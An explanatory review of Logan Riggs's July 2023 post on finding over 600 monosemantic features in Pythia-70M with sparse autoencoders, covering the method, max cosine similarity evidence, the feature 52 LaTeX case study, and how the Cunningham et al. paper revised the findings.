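# Logan Riggs's July 2023 post on 600+ monosemantic features, and how it has held up

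## What was the project looking for, and how does a sparse autoencoder look for it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to try to split that activity into parts a person can understand. On 5 July 2023, Logan Riggs's post *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* reported that an SAE had learned more than 600 such parts from one layer of Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters. Riggs was working in an open online collaboration with Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey. In September, the group's paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), set out the method formally and compared it with older ones. A month later, *Towards Monosemanticity*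 (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results from a separate effort at the AI company Anthropic. SAEs have since become a common tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations. Pythia-70M is a transformer, the usual design for language models. Each of its layers contains a feed-forward block (an MLP) whose 2,048 neurons each produce one value per token. The obvious way to learn what a layer represents is to look at the text on which each neuron is active.

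This often fails. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example of a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that responds to a single kind of thing monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between layers hard to follow. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that one connection stands for 25 possible relations, and nobody can examine them separately. Polysemanticity seems to be worse in language models. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or under 2%, according to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*.

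Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It assumes that the features a network represents correspond to directions in the space of activations, where a direction is a fixed pattern of values across all the neurons. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are *almost* at right angles. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store their features along these almost perpendicular directions. Because the directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes others appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time, since few are then active together. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features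 when the features were often active together, but stored more than two when they were rare.

Under superposition, each neuron contributes to many directions, so one would expect neurons to be polysemantic. Superposition also means that the search has to allow for more directions than neurons. Classical methods such as principal component analysis cannot do this, because they return at most one direction per dimension.

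The hypothesis may be wrong or incomplete. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways for neurons to become polysemantic. The features might lie at right angles to each other but not line up with the neurons, the network might encode them non-linearly, or its representations might be compositional without containing separate features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need several dimensions. An SAE is built on the assumption that features are single directions and that few are active at a time.

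### How the autoencoder works

Cunningham and colleagues use "network features" for the unknown directions that the language model is thought to use, and "dictionary features" for the directions that an SAE learns. Together, the learned directions make up the dictionary. The aim is a dictionary that contains a close counterpart to every network feature.

Let x be the list of activations for one token, with d numbers in it. The SAE holds a matrix M, whose rows are the dictionary features f₁, f₂ and so on, each scaled to length 1. It also holds a list of offsets b, one per feature. It first computes a strength for every feature:

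c = ReLU(Mx + b)

Multiplying M by x measures how far x points along each dictionary feature. The offset raises or lowers that measurement, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the features:

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Training adjusts M and b, over millions of activation lists, to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ||x − x̂||² + α||c||₁

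The first term is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activations, so it penalizes inaccuracy. The second is the sum of all the strengths times a constant α, so it penalizes explanations that use many features or use them strongly. The features are scaled to length 1 because training could otherwise lengthen them and shrink the strengths to match, which would lower the second term without changing the rebuilt activations.

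An example with two neurons and three dictionary features shows how the terms work. Let f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with activations x = (3, 4) and α = 0.1. The dot products of x with the three features are 3, 4 and 5. How strongly each feature activates then depends on the offsets.

| Offsets b | Strengths c | Rebuilt x̂ | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
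| (0, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 5) | (6, 8) | 25 | 1.2 | 26.2 |
| (0, 0, −5) | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (−4, −4, 0) | (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without offsets, the overlapping features all switch on and the SAE counts the same activity twice. Negative offsets filter out this interference. Two settings then rebuild x perfectly, and the sparsity penalty is lower for the one that uses only f₃. The numbers in the table would be the same if the language model had really produced (3, 4) by combining two separate features with strengths 3 and 4, so the loss cannot distinguish these cases.

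The penalty also tends to make SAEs of this kind underestimate how strongly their features are active. The best strength here is 4.95 rather than 5, because going slightly below 5 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. In a discussion under the 2022 report that introduced the method, a commenter gave a starker example, in which an SAE that has to rebuild the number 2, with α equal to 1, does best by outputting 3/2.

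### From toy data to a small transformer

The 2022 report was Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted that December. They began with artificial data because they knew the right answer for it. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and made each data point by mixing about five of them. Some directions turned up more often than others, and some tended to appear together. An SAE trained only on the mixtures recovered the original directions almost completely, which somewhat surprised the researchers. With too small a penalty, an SAE could reconstruct the data well and still learn the wrong directions. But penalties across nearly a tenfold range worked, and so did dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

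The true features of a real model are unknown, so the three researchers looked for signs that had accompanied success on the toy data. One such sign was dead features, which are dictionary features that never become active once the dictionary is larger than it needs to be. The results were different on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead features, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions. The researchers took the absence of dead features as "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features in a model with a 256-dimensional internal state. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure because many readers took it more seriously than he had intended. He also strongly suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough.

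The next step was to shrink the model. *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted in April 2023, used a language model with an internal state of only 16 dimensions and 64 neurons per MLP. The toy and real results now resembled each other much more closely. The three estimated that the layer held between 512 and 1,024 features and, after labelling a sample by hand, that roughly 600 were easy to label. The slides show 31 randomly chosen features. One is active on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another on Greek letters, and another on the 9 in dates of the form 19xx. Six are marked "polysemantic", most with a question mark.

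This figure of 600 matches the one in Riggs's title only by coincidence. The April number is an extrapolation from a hand-labelled sample in a layer of 64 neurons. The July number is for a layer of 2,048 neurons in a different and far larger model, and Riggs used another method to reach it.

In early June 2023 Cunningham and Riggs reproduced the toy results and released their code, which mattered because the original code was proprietary. Within two weeks they had repeated the language-model experiment on a small transformer of their own, with a 32-dimensional internal state and 128 neurons per MLP. It was a poor language model, with a loss of 5.13. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 170, so on average the model was as uncertain about the next token as if choosing among 170 equally likely ones. They also fixed a flaw in the original method, which divided the sparsity penalty by the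 dictionary size. Without that division, one value of α worked across a wide range of dictionary sizes.

Cunningham and Riggs checked whether the learned features were just individual neurons. They used an index of how many neurons a feature effectively involves, which would be 1 for a feature confined to one neuron and 128 for a feature spread evenly over all of them. The features that recurred across dictionaries averaged about 85, so they were not single neurons. But a random direction scores 82, so the result is not evidence of structure either. Some accounts of superposition had predicted features concentrated on fewer neurons, where the network's non-linearity could filter out interference. Cunningham and Riggs found only two such features.

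### Why agreement between dictionaries counts as evidence

To tell good features from bad ones without an answer key, the group relied on max cosine similarity (MCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite. The MCS of a feature f against a second dictionary is its similarity to the closest feature there:

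MCS(f) = the largest value of cos(f, g) over all features g in the second dictionary

The measure and the argument for it both came from the December 2022 report. Riggs wrote that "there are many ways to be wrong & only one way to be right". If two SAEs start from different random weights and still learn the same direction, the match is probably not a coincidence.

In the small transformer, the MCS values fell into two groups, one near 1 and one near 0.3. Huben examined the lower group in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, posted on 22 June 2023. He compared a learned dictionary of 1,024 features with one of 8,192, then did the same for two dictionaries of random numbers. The values below 0.5 had almost the same distribution in both comparisons, so the features in the lower group matched the second dictionary no better than random directions would. More than 90%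 of the features in a dictionary of 256 had a close match in a larger one. That share fell below 25% for a dictionary of 4,096, although the number of matched features kept rising with dictionary size.

The value of 0.3 follows from geometry. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proved that random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them is approximately normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. MCS is the largest of many such cosines, and the largest of about 4,000 typically lies some 3.6 standard deviations above the mean.

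- With d = 128, the standard deviation is 0.088, and the best match by chance is about 3.6 × 0.088 ≈ 0.32.
- With d = 2,048, as in an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the standard deviation is 0.022, and the best match by chance is about 0.08.

The feature that Riggs studied most closely in July had an MCS of 0.99, which means an angle of about 8 degrees. By the bound that Cai and colleagues give, the probability that two random directions in 2,048 dimensions match this closely has more than 1,700 zeros after the decimal point. Comparing against directions drawn evenly from the whole space is a lenient test, because MLP activations are mostly positive and any two lists of positive numbers point in broadly similar directions. Two random lists of positive numbers can easily reach a cosine similarity of 0.6, but they do not reach 0.99.

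### What agreement leaves open

So the matches are not luck, but they may still reflect the data or the training method more than the language model. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proved that two SAEs converge on the same features if they share an objective, see enough data from the same source, train successfully, and the objective has only one best dictionary. None of these conditions concerns what the language model does with its activations, so if the objective favours the wrong directions, both SAEs will learn the same wrong ones.

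*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, describes how this could happen. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. The model's features are then blue, red, square and circle, and every object activates two of them. An SAE with room for four features will instead learn "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", because then only one is active at a time and the penalty is lower. This corresponds to choosing f₃ over f₁ and f₂ in the table above. A second SAE would learn the same four features, so every MCS would be close to 1, and each feature would look monosemantic to a human reader.

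The data can mislead in a similar way, because activations carry patterns from the text whether or not the model uses them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar SAE quality scores for trained transformers and for ones with random weights.

Low agreement is ambiguous too. Huben conjectured in June 2023 that a dictionary that is too small learns the most common features first, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) has since proved this under stated assumptions. If so, a real feature can lack a match because the other dictionary had no room for it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two runs with large dictionaries, of 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of them. MCS compares one SAE with another without running the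 language model, so it can't show that the model uses a direction. Showing that requires changing the activations along the direction and measuring the effect on the model's predictions.

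## What did the July 2023 post show?

*(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* reports 600 or more features in the MLP activations of layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the third of the model's six layers, which are numbered from zero. Riggs expected the layer to have between 8,000 and 16,000 learnable features, four to eight times its number of neurons. Riggs gave no derivation for this estimate, which implies that the SAE had found about 4 to 8% of the features. Riggs wrote the post alone and thanked Cunningham for co-developing the code.

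One example in the post shows how an SAE breaks down real activations. When the model reads ` Let u be f(8). Let w`, most dictionary features are inactive on the last token, and two are strongly active:

activations ≈ 4 × [the letter "w"] + 7 × ["Let" followed by a variable]

The labels in brackets are Riggs's interpretations. Most of the post tests one such interpretation in detail, for dictionary feature 52.

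### When is feature 52 active?

Feature 52 had an MCS of about 0.99. Riggs interpreted it as representing the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting system in which authors write mathematics between dollar signs, as in `$x + y$`. A dollar sign can also close a formula or come before a price. The model processes text from left to right, so it has to use the preceding text to distinguish these uses.

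Riggs credited Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, with picking out feature 52 as "surprisingly interesting", and also wanted a feature that combined several neurons. Because the feature was not chosen at random, the case study can show how good a dictionary feature can be but not what a typical one is like.

Riggs ran 500,000 tokens through the model and first looked at the text on which the feature was most active. In the top example, its activation reached 3.5 on one opening dollar sign and 5 on another, and it stayed inactive on closing ones. But the strongest examples can mislead, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) had recently shown in the same model, Pythia-70M. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples for one layer 1 neuron were German words beginning with "Schönhe", but the neuron is also active on many unrelated phrases,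 including "prime factors".

To guard against this, Riggs sampled examples from across the feature's activation range, one between 1 and 2, another between 2 and 3, and so on. These were mainly LaTeX too. One exception was a very weak activation of 0.14 on the dollar sign in `$ 100 billion tariff`. That is less than 3% of the top example's activation, so it could be interference that the SAE's offset failed to filter out. The model may also represent prices mostly along other directions. Later that July, Cunningham described a feature in the previous layer that was active on `£`, `€` and `$` in a list of prices, in *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*.

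A handful of samples can't show how much of the feature's activity is of this weak kind. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to a later Anthropic study, explains why the share matters. If only the strongest activations fit the label, amplifying the feature can still change a model's behaviour. But an alarm that shut down an AI system whenever a "code error" feature became active would often go off when there was no error, and raising the threshold would make it miss some real errors.

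Riggs also deleted tokens from the context one at a time, reran the model and measured the feature's activation on the last token. Deleting `)$`, which closes an earlier formula, lowered the activation on the final ` $` from 5 to 3.5. Deleting words such as "where", "let" or "for" had a similar effect. The feature therefore depends on context as well as on the dollar sign itself.

Still, a fall to 3.5 is smaller than the label suggests. If the text contained no other dollar signs, then without `)$` the final one would close the first formula, and a feature that detected only opening signs would drop to zero. Spacing may explain part of the remaining activation, because writers usually put a space before an opening dollar sign but not before a closing one, and the token ` $` includes the space. Deleting single tokens can also miss tokens that matter, as Riggs pointed out in the comments under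 the next post, *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*. If either of two tokens is enough to keep a feature active, deleting just one of them changes nothing.

For the most systematic test, Riggs wrote new text. Adding the word "sold" immediately lowered the activation, while combining mathematical words seemed to raise it. Riggs then placed each token in the model's vocabulary in front of ` for all $`. The tokens that raised the activation most were mainly ones that end a LaTeX formula, though Riggs could not explain all of them. Only 97 tokens lowered it, and those with the strongest effect were related to money. Since nothing else in the text changed, the added token must have caused the difference. But "for all" is a common phrase in mathematics, and more tokens might have lowered the activation in a neutral sentence.

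Riggs then looked for the tokens that activated the feature most when each was the only input. Only the first fit the LaTeX interpretation. Riggs suggested that such inputs may be too unlike the text the model normally processes.

None of these tests measures how often the feature is right. To measure that, one would need a large set of labelled dollar signs, which could be used to calculate the feature's precision (the share of its activations that fall on opening LaTeX signs) and its recall (the share of opening LaTeX signs on which it is active). Riggs proposed labelling text this way and training sparse probes on it, which are linear probes that may use only a few neurons. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recommended Gurnee's paper, which does this for more than 100 properties of text. Some of its labels concern LaTeX, including one for tokens inside an inline formula, but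 that label excludes the dollar signs themselves, so Riggs would have needed a new one.

High scores would not have proved that the features were monosemantic either. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that picked out the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in a labelled test set. In the raw counts, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section titles. Gurnee and colleagues call it "extremely difficult" to prove that a neuron is monosemantic, because a random sample may miss a rare second meaning. If feature 52 had a second meaning that occurred once in every million tokens, Riggs's 500,000 tokens would probably not have contained it.

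### Does the model use the feature?

To test this, Riggs subtracted the feature's direction from the neuron activations, in proportion to how active the feature was, and checked how well the model predicted the next tokens in the text. Only the predictions for LaTeX-related tokens appeared to change, with some tokens becoming less likely and others more likely.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The subtraction only has an effect when feature 52 is active, which is mainly in LaTeX, so subtracting almost any direction at those moments would mostly affect LaTeX tokens. Riggs did not report a comparison with a random direction of the same size. The mixed effects are also hard to interpret. By contrast, when Gurnee and colleagues zeroed a single French-text neuron in Pythia-70M, the model's loss on French text rose by 8% on average.

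Riggs listed two further tests as failures. The first was the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the model's output weights to see which tokens it directly makes more or less likely. It showed nothing meaningful for feature 52 or for the ten features with the highest MCS. The method can work on MLP neurons, as when Gurnee and colleagues applied it to neurons that activate on sentence-ending punctuation and found that they make most capitalized tokens more likely and most lowercase ones less likely.

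In the second failed test, Riggs ranked tokens by how much their scores changed after the subtraction, and the top-ranked tokens made no sense. This is compatible with the LaTeX result, which covered only the tokens that actually came next, not the whole vocabulary. The nonsense may be partly due to the vocabulary. For the next post, Riggs excluded several tokens with unusually large output weights from the logit lens, after Gurnee suggested that Pythia's tokenizer might never produce them. Even so, Riggs wrote in that post that subtracting the MLP features "didn't always make sense", and contrasted them with new features from the residual stream. The July post therefore gives much better evidence about when feature 52 is active than about what it does.

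### Is it more than a single neuron?

Riggs wrote that it would be "pretty lame" if the SAE had only rediscovered a neuron that was already monosemantic. Another of Riggs's dictionaries seemed to have copied the neurons, with one feature for each, and Riggs used this dictionary as a control. A high MCS does not rule out such copying, because two dictionaries that copied the neurons would agree perfectly.

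Riggs took the ten examples on which feature 52 was most active and counted the neurons that exceeded a threshold in all ten. Many neurons were above 0, but only three were above 0.5. Because some neurons have a much smaller range than others, Riggs also compared each neuron with its own usual values. Sixty neurons were above their 80th percentile in all ten examples, compared with one for a feature from the control dictionary. Riggs also looked at the feature's weights on individual neurons, and gave an overall estimate of 3 to 80 neurons, or perhaps several hundred, depending on the counting method.

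The figure of 60 partly reflects how similar the ten examples are. If they all contain a dollar sign in mathematical text, many neurons will behave alike in all of them, whatever the feature's weights. The control feature only partly deals with this, because Riggs could not find any meaning in it, and its ten examples may have had less in common. The weights are better evidence. The control feature had one weight of 2.9 and no other above 0.04, whereas feature 52 involved more neurons. Even at the low estimate of three neurons, feature 52 would be a genuine combination. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that were each active on many other things, but whose sum separated the phrase "social security" almost perfectly from every other word pair they observed.

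So feature 52 is probably not a copied neuron. That doesn't establish superposition, which, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, requires showing that a layer has more features than neurons. Cunningham and Riggs came closer in their earlier experiment, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, where they reported many more matching features than the layer's 128 neurons. The July post applied the method to a more capable model, but found only about 600 matching features in a layer of 2,048 neurons.

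### How well supported is the number 600?

Riggs acknowledged that a single case study could be cherry-picked, and so spent about two minutes looking at each of the 70 features with the highest MCS, less than 12% of the 600. Riggs linked to a spreadsheet of the results but did not say in the post how many of the 70 seemed monosemantic.

Riggs chose the 70 features with the highest MCS, not a random sample. If 70 randomly chosen features had all been clear, one could be about 95% confident that at least 96% of the 600 were clear too. But the features with the highest MCS may be unusually easy to interpret. In *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, Cunningham found that the best-matched features in a residual-stream dictionary scored higher for interpretability than the rest. Cunningham suggested that this could be because dictionaries agree most closely on simple, common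 features, such as one for the word "a".

The evidence for the other 530 or so features is that they matched between dictionaries. Riggs did not specify in the text how high a feature's MCS had to be for it to count. The June replication had counted features with an MCS above 0.9, and the July figure may use the same threshold. The exact threshold would matter little if Pythia-70M's features fell into two clearly separate groups, as the small transformer's had. "600+" is most likely the number of directions that two dictionaries shared. The claim that they are monosemantic is extrapolated from the features that Riggs inspected.

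Riggs also found that some features with a low MCS were good. Feature 1580, for example, affected only the prediction right after the letters "rom", where the text continued with "berg" or "eters". In general, the features seemed more polysemantic as the MCS fell. Riggs could not check most of the low-MCS features because they were dead, with fewer than ten activations and usually none. Ten activations in a sample of 500,000 tokens is one per 50,000, so a working feature for a rare word could also have been counted as dead.

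If the dead features appeared because the dictionary was too large, as with the toy data of 2022, the layer has fewer than the 8,000 to 16,000 features Riggs expected. The September paper suggests a training problem instead. Cunningham and colleagues write that in an MLP dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret. More features survived when the SAE used separate matrices to compute the strengths and to rebuild the activations. If a change to the SAE can revive features, dead features are weak evidence of how many the layer contains.

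In a later update to the post, Riggs reported training other dictionaries on more data and finding more low-MCS features, which one dictionary had learned and another had not, that seemed meaningful. These extra features make 600 look less like an upper limit. Riggs promised to give a percentage later.

### What Riggs hoped to do with the features

The larger aim was to learn all the features behind a model's behaviour and then "pick & choose" the desired ones, such as honesty. This would require a nearly complete dictionary of features with predictable effects on the model's output. The 600 features were a small part of the total Riggs estimated, and their effects on output were mostly unclear. Those the post describes in detail concern letters, word fragments and punctuation.

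Riggs named four next steps:

- Learn all the features of a layer, so that the model's perplexity hardly changes when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. The post gives no such figure for the July dictionary.
- Test whether features in one layer feed into features in the next. A layer-1 feature for repeated words, for example, might contribute to several features in layer 2.
- Measure what share of the low-MCS features are meaningful.
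- Train dictionaries on much larger models, to see whether more interesting features appear, such as personality traits.

Riggs also wanted to compare SAEs with older methods such as principal component analysis, and to decide which measures of success matter. Possible measures included how simple the features are, whether a person can explain them, and whether they still behave as predicted on unfamiliar text.

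## How did the post lead to the Cunningham et al. paper, and what changed on the way?

In the ten weeks between the July post and the September paper, the group switched from studying MLP neurons to studying the residual stream, and replaced Riggs's reading of examples with an automatic score. Riggs made the first change within two weeks, in *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*.

### A different part of the model

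The residual stream is a list of numbers, 512 per token in Pythia-70M, that every layer reads from and adds to. The model computes its predictions from the final list. Riggs reported more than 3,000 features in the stream after layer 2. His examples come from a dictionary of only 2,048 features, so the count presumably refers to the largest dictionary he had trained, which had 4,096. If the features are real, the model represents almost six for each of the stream's 512 dimensions. The superposition hypothesis predicts that a model will represent more features than it has dimensions, which the MLP result had not shown.

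The features also had clearer effects on the model's output. Subtracting a feature that was active in capitalized titles lowered the log-probability of " Of" by 4, making it about 55 times less likely. The logit lens, which had failed on the MLP features, now gave sensible results. For example, a feature for last names promoted "Jr", "Sr" and name endings such as "hoff" and "worth".

Most of the features stood for one word or for related tokens such as "not" and "'t". A few depended on more of the text, including one for German and one for Stack Exchange's question format. A label could still overstate what a feature detected. Riggs described one feature as "[word] and [word]", and a commenter suggested that it might only detect that the previous token was "and". Riggs mostly agreed, but said that deleting the word before "and" sometimes mattered too.

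High agreement between dictionaries did not guarantee an interesting feature either. Across many layers and model sizes, the feature with the highest MCS was active at the beginning and end of a text's first sentence. Riggs thought it corresponded to "outlier dimensions", a few positions in the residual stream with unusually large values. Training strongly pushes an SAE to learn such a direction, because missing it would cause a large reconstruction error.

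Riggs had written the post quickly and had not yet compared the features with those from other methods. Cunningham made a first comparison on 17 July.

### Replacing the reader with a score

Cunningham borrowed a procedure that researchers at OpenAI had used to explain the neurons of GPT-2. It works as follows:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and record the feature's activation on every token.
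2. Pick the 20 fragments with the strongest activations, show five of them to GPT-4 with the activations marked, and ask it to describe when the feature is active.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activations in five other strong fragments and five random ones.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations over all 640 tokens. This is the feature's autointerpretability score.

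The procedure includes strongly activating fragments because 640 random tokens would rarely contain a strong activation. The random fragments must contain some activation, and the procedure skips any feature with fewer than 20 such fragments, so dead features do not lower a dictionary's average.

Cunningham first scored an MLP dictionary from layer 1, the layer before the one Riggs had studied. Its features scored higher on average than single neurons and random directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible, did no better than the neurons. The dictionary had 2,048 features for 2,048 neurons, so the result favours the SAE's directions over the neurons but isn't evidence that the layer has more features than neurons. It was also the only MLP dictionary Cunningham had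 tested.

SAE features have an advantage over plain directions because their negative offsets set weak activations to zero. Cunningham et al. checked whether this explained the result. The features still scored higher without the offsets, and adding similar offsets to random directions did not noticeably help them. But without the offsets, the descriptions became almost useless for predicting activity within the random fragments.

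A feature can also score low because GPT-4 described it poorly. GPT-4 described a feature that was active on `£`, `€` and `$` as one for the dollar sign, and the feature scored only 0.38. Cunningham thought a description covering other currencies would have scored better.

In the residual stream, the learned features scored no higher overall than the individual dimensions, which researchers had little reason to expect to mean anything on their own. But when Cunningham scored the strong and the random fragments separately, the learned features did better on both.

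The reason is that some dimensions stay high throughout a fragment, for instance in text that consists largely of numbers. A description such as "numeric values" then separates strong fragments from random ones but predicts nothing about the differences between tokens within a fragment. Invented activations for two four-token fragments show how large the effect can be:

| Fragment | Real activations | Predicted activations | Correlation |
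|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6, 10, 10, 6 | 9, 9, 7, 7 | 0 |
| Random | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Both combined | all eight values | all eight values | 0.89 |

### The scores in the paper

Cunningham and colleagues focused mainly on the residual stream and extended the scoring to all six layers of Pythia-70M. They scored 150 features for each method and compared the SAE with individual dimensions, random directions, PCA and ICA. The SAE's features scored far higher in the early layers, but their lead shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE had almost no advantage in the last layer.

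The team suggested that features in later layers may be more complex, and that they are often best described by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 does not see in this procedure. If so, the shrinking lead would be partly a fault of the test. But the scores alone are not enough to tell this apart from SAEs simply working less well in later layers.

The paper also deals with the problem Cunningham had run into in July. On random fragments alone, all scores were lower, but the SAE still scored higher than the other methods, especially in the early layers. The team also limited PCA and ICA to as many active directions per token as the SAE used, which removed only a small part of the gap. The comparison with ICA was still unequal, because ICA was slow to run and the team therefore gave it much less data than the SAEs.

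All of these results concern averages, and say little about how well the descriptions fit in absolute terms. The paper lists the first five features of the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
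| The number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The scores average about 0.31. Even the best score, 0.57, means the predictions account for only about a third of the variation in activity (0.57² ≈ 0.32), and it belongs to a feature whose description combines a number with people's names. The score measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity, so a polysemantic feature can also score well if its description is good.

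The scores also do not indicate how many features a layer has, because they were about the same for dictionaries of different sizes, including some with fewer features than dimensions. The team looked for a natural balance between sparsity and accuracy, but accuracy fell smoothly as they raised the sparsity penalty, with no bend in the curve to mark a best setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts, though they thought confirming it would take many more experiments.

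This weakens Riggs's argument for MCS, which assumed there is only one way to be right. The paper no longer relies on matches between dictionaries to make its case. In a companion post, *Sparse Autoencoders: Future Work* (2023), Riggs wrote that features shared by two dictionaries are "realer", but qualified this with "maybe".

### Testing the effect on the model's output

The July post had little evidence that the model used feature 52. For the paper, the team ran a more demanding test on Pythia-410M, a larger model with 24 layers. They used the indirect object identification task, in which a model completes sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the expected answer is "Bob". If the first sentence mentions Vanessa instead of Bob, the answer should be "Vanessa".

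The team ran the model on both versions and recorded the strength of every dictionary feature at layer 11. They then ran the original sentence again and gave a selected set of features the strengths they had in the altered one:

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here x is the original residual stream at one token, cⱼ is the strength of feature j in the original sentence, c̄ⱼ is its strength in the altered sentence, and the sum covers the selected features. If these features carry the relevant information, the model should now make nearly the same predictions as it does for the altered sentence. The team measured the remaining difference with KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. An automated search over 50 examples ranked the features by how much they reduced this divergence.

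Changing SAE features brought the predictions closer to the target with fewer and smaller edits than changing PCA components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the advantage seems to come from the penalty. Riggs had not made such a comparison with other directions when he subtracted feature 52.

However, PCA can eventually reproduce the target exactly, because its components together contain all the information in the layer. The SAEs could not, and those with a stronger sparsity penalty stopped further from the target. The experiment also covers only one task, and it tests whether small sets of features control the answer, not whether people can interpret those features.

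Case studies connect a feature's meaning to its effect more directly. One feature was active mainly on apostrophes, and removing it mostly lowered the model's prediction of "s", the letter that follows in words like "let's". Two others responded to the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". The team chose the example deliberately, as with feature 52. They searched for features active on the apostrophe in a particular sentence and passed over stronger candidates, one of which read mainly from an outlier dimension.

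The team also took one of the next steps from the July post, tracing how features in one layer feed into features in the next. They started from a feature in the last layer that predicts a closing parenthesis, removed the previous layer's features one at a time, and kept those whose removal weakened that feature most. Repeating this layer by layer gave a small circuit, a chain of features that leads to the prediction. Many features in the chain had counterparts in neighbouring layers that pointed in similar directions, so part of the circuit shows the residual stream carrying the same information forward rather than the model computing something new. The team also tried to find such connections from the model's weights alone, but found nothing meaningful.

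### What the revisions changed

Cunningham and colleagues first posted the paper on 15 September 2023 and revised it on 19 September and 4 October. In the first version, they claimed that removing a single dictionary feature erased information about gender better than LEACE, a method that deletes a concept so that no linear probe can recover it. They removed the section with this claim in the 19 September revision, and the revision history does not include a reason. The team's announcement of 21 September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, does not mention the erasure result.

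The revisions also changed the account of MLP activations, the neuron values in which Riggs had found the 600 features. In the second version, the team wrote that they had not been able to learn very interpretable dictionaries for these "mid-MLP" activations. The announcement two days later nevertheless advertised interpretable, monosemantic features for both the residual stream and MLPs.

In the third version, the team described their MLP results as a "mixed success". Many features were more interpretable than the neurons, but outside the early layers, many others were dead. Features died even without a sparsity penalty. The team attributes this to the MLP's non-linearity, which they say leaves much of the activation space unused, so a feature can easily get stuck where it is hardly ever active. For the published MLP scores, they used dictionaries with only as many features as neurons.

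These statements are less contradictory than they sound, because a feature can be more interpretable than a typical neuron without being very interpretable. They also do not refute Riggs's count, since a dictionary can contain several hundred good features and many dead ones. But Riggs had expected 8,000 to 16,000 features in the layer, and two months later the team still could not reliably learn more features than there were neurons in the middle and later MLP layers.

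### How much the dictionaries missed

Riggs had hoped for dictionaries whose reconstructions could replace a layer's activations with hardly any change in the model's perplexity. When the team replaced the residual stream activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40.

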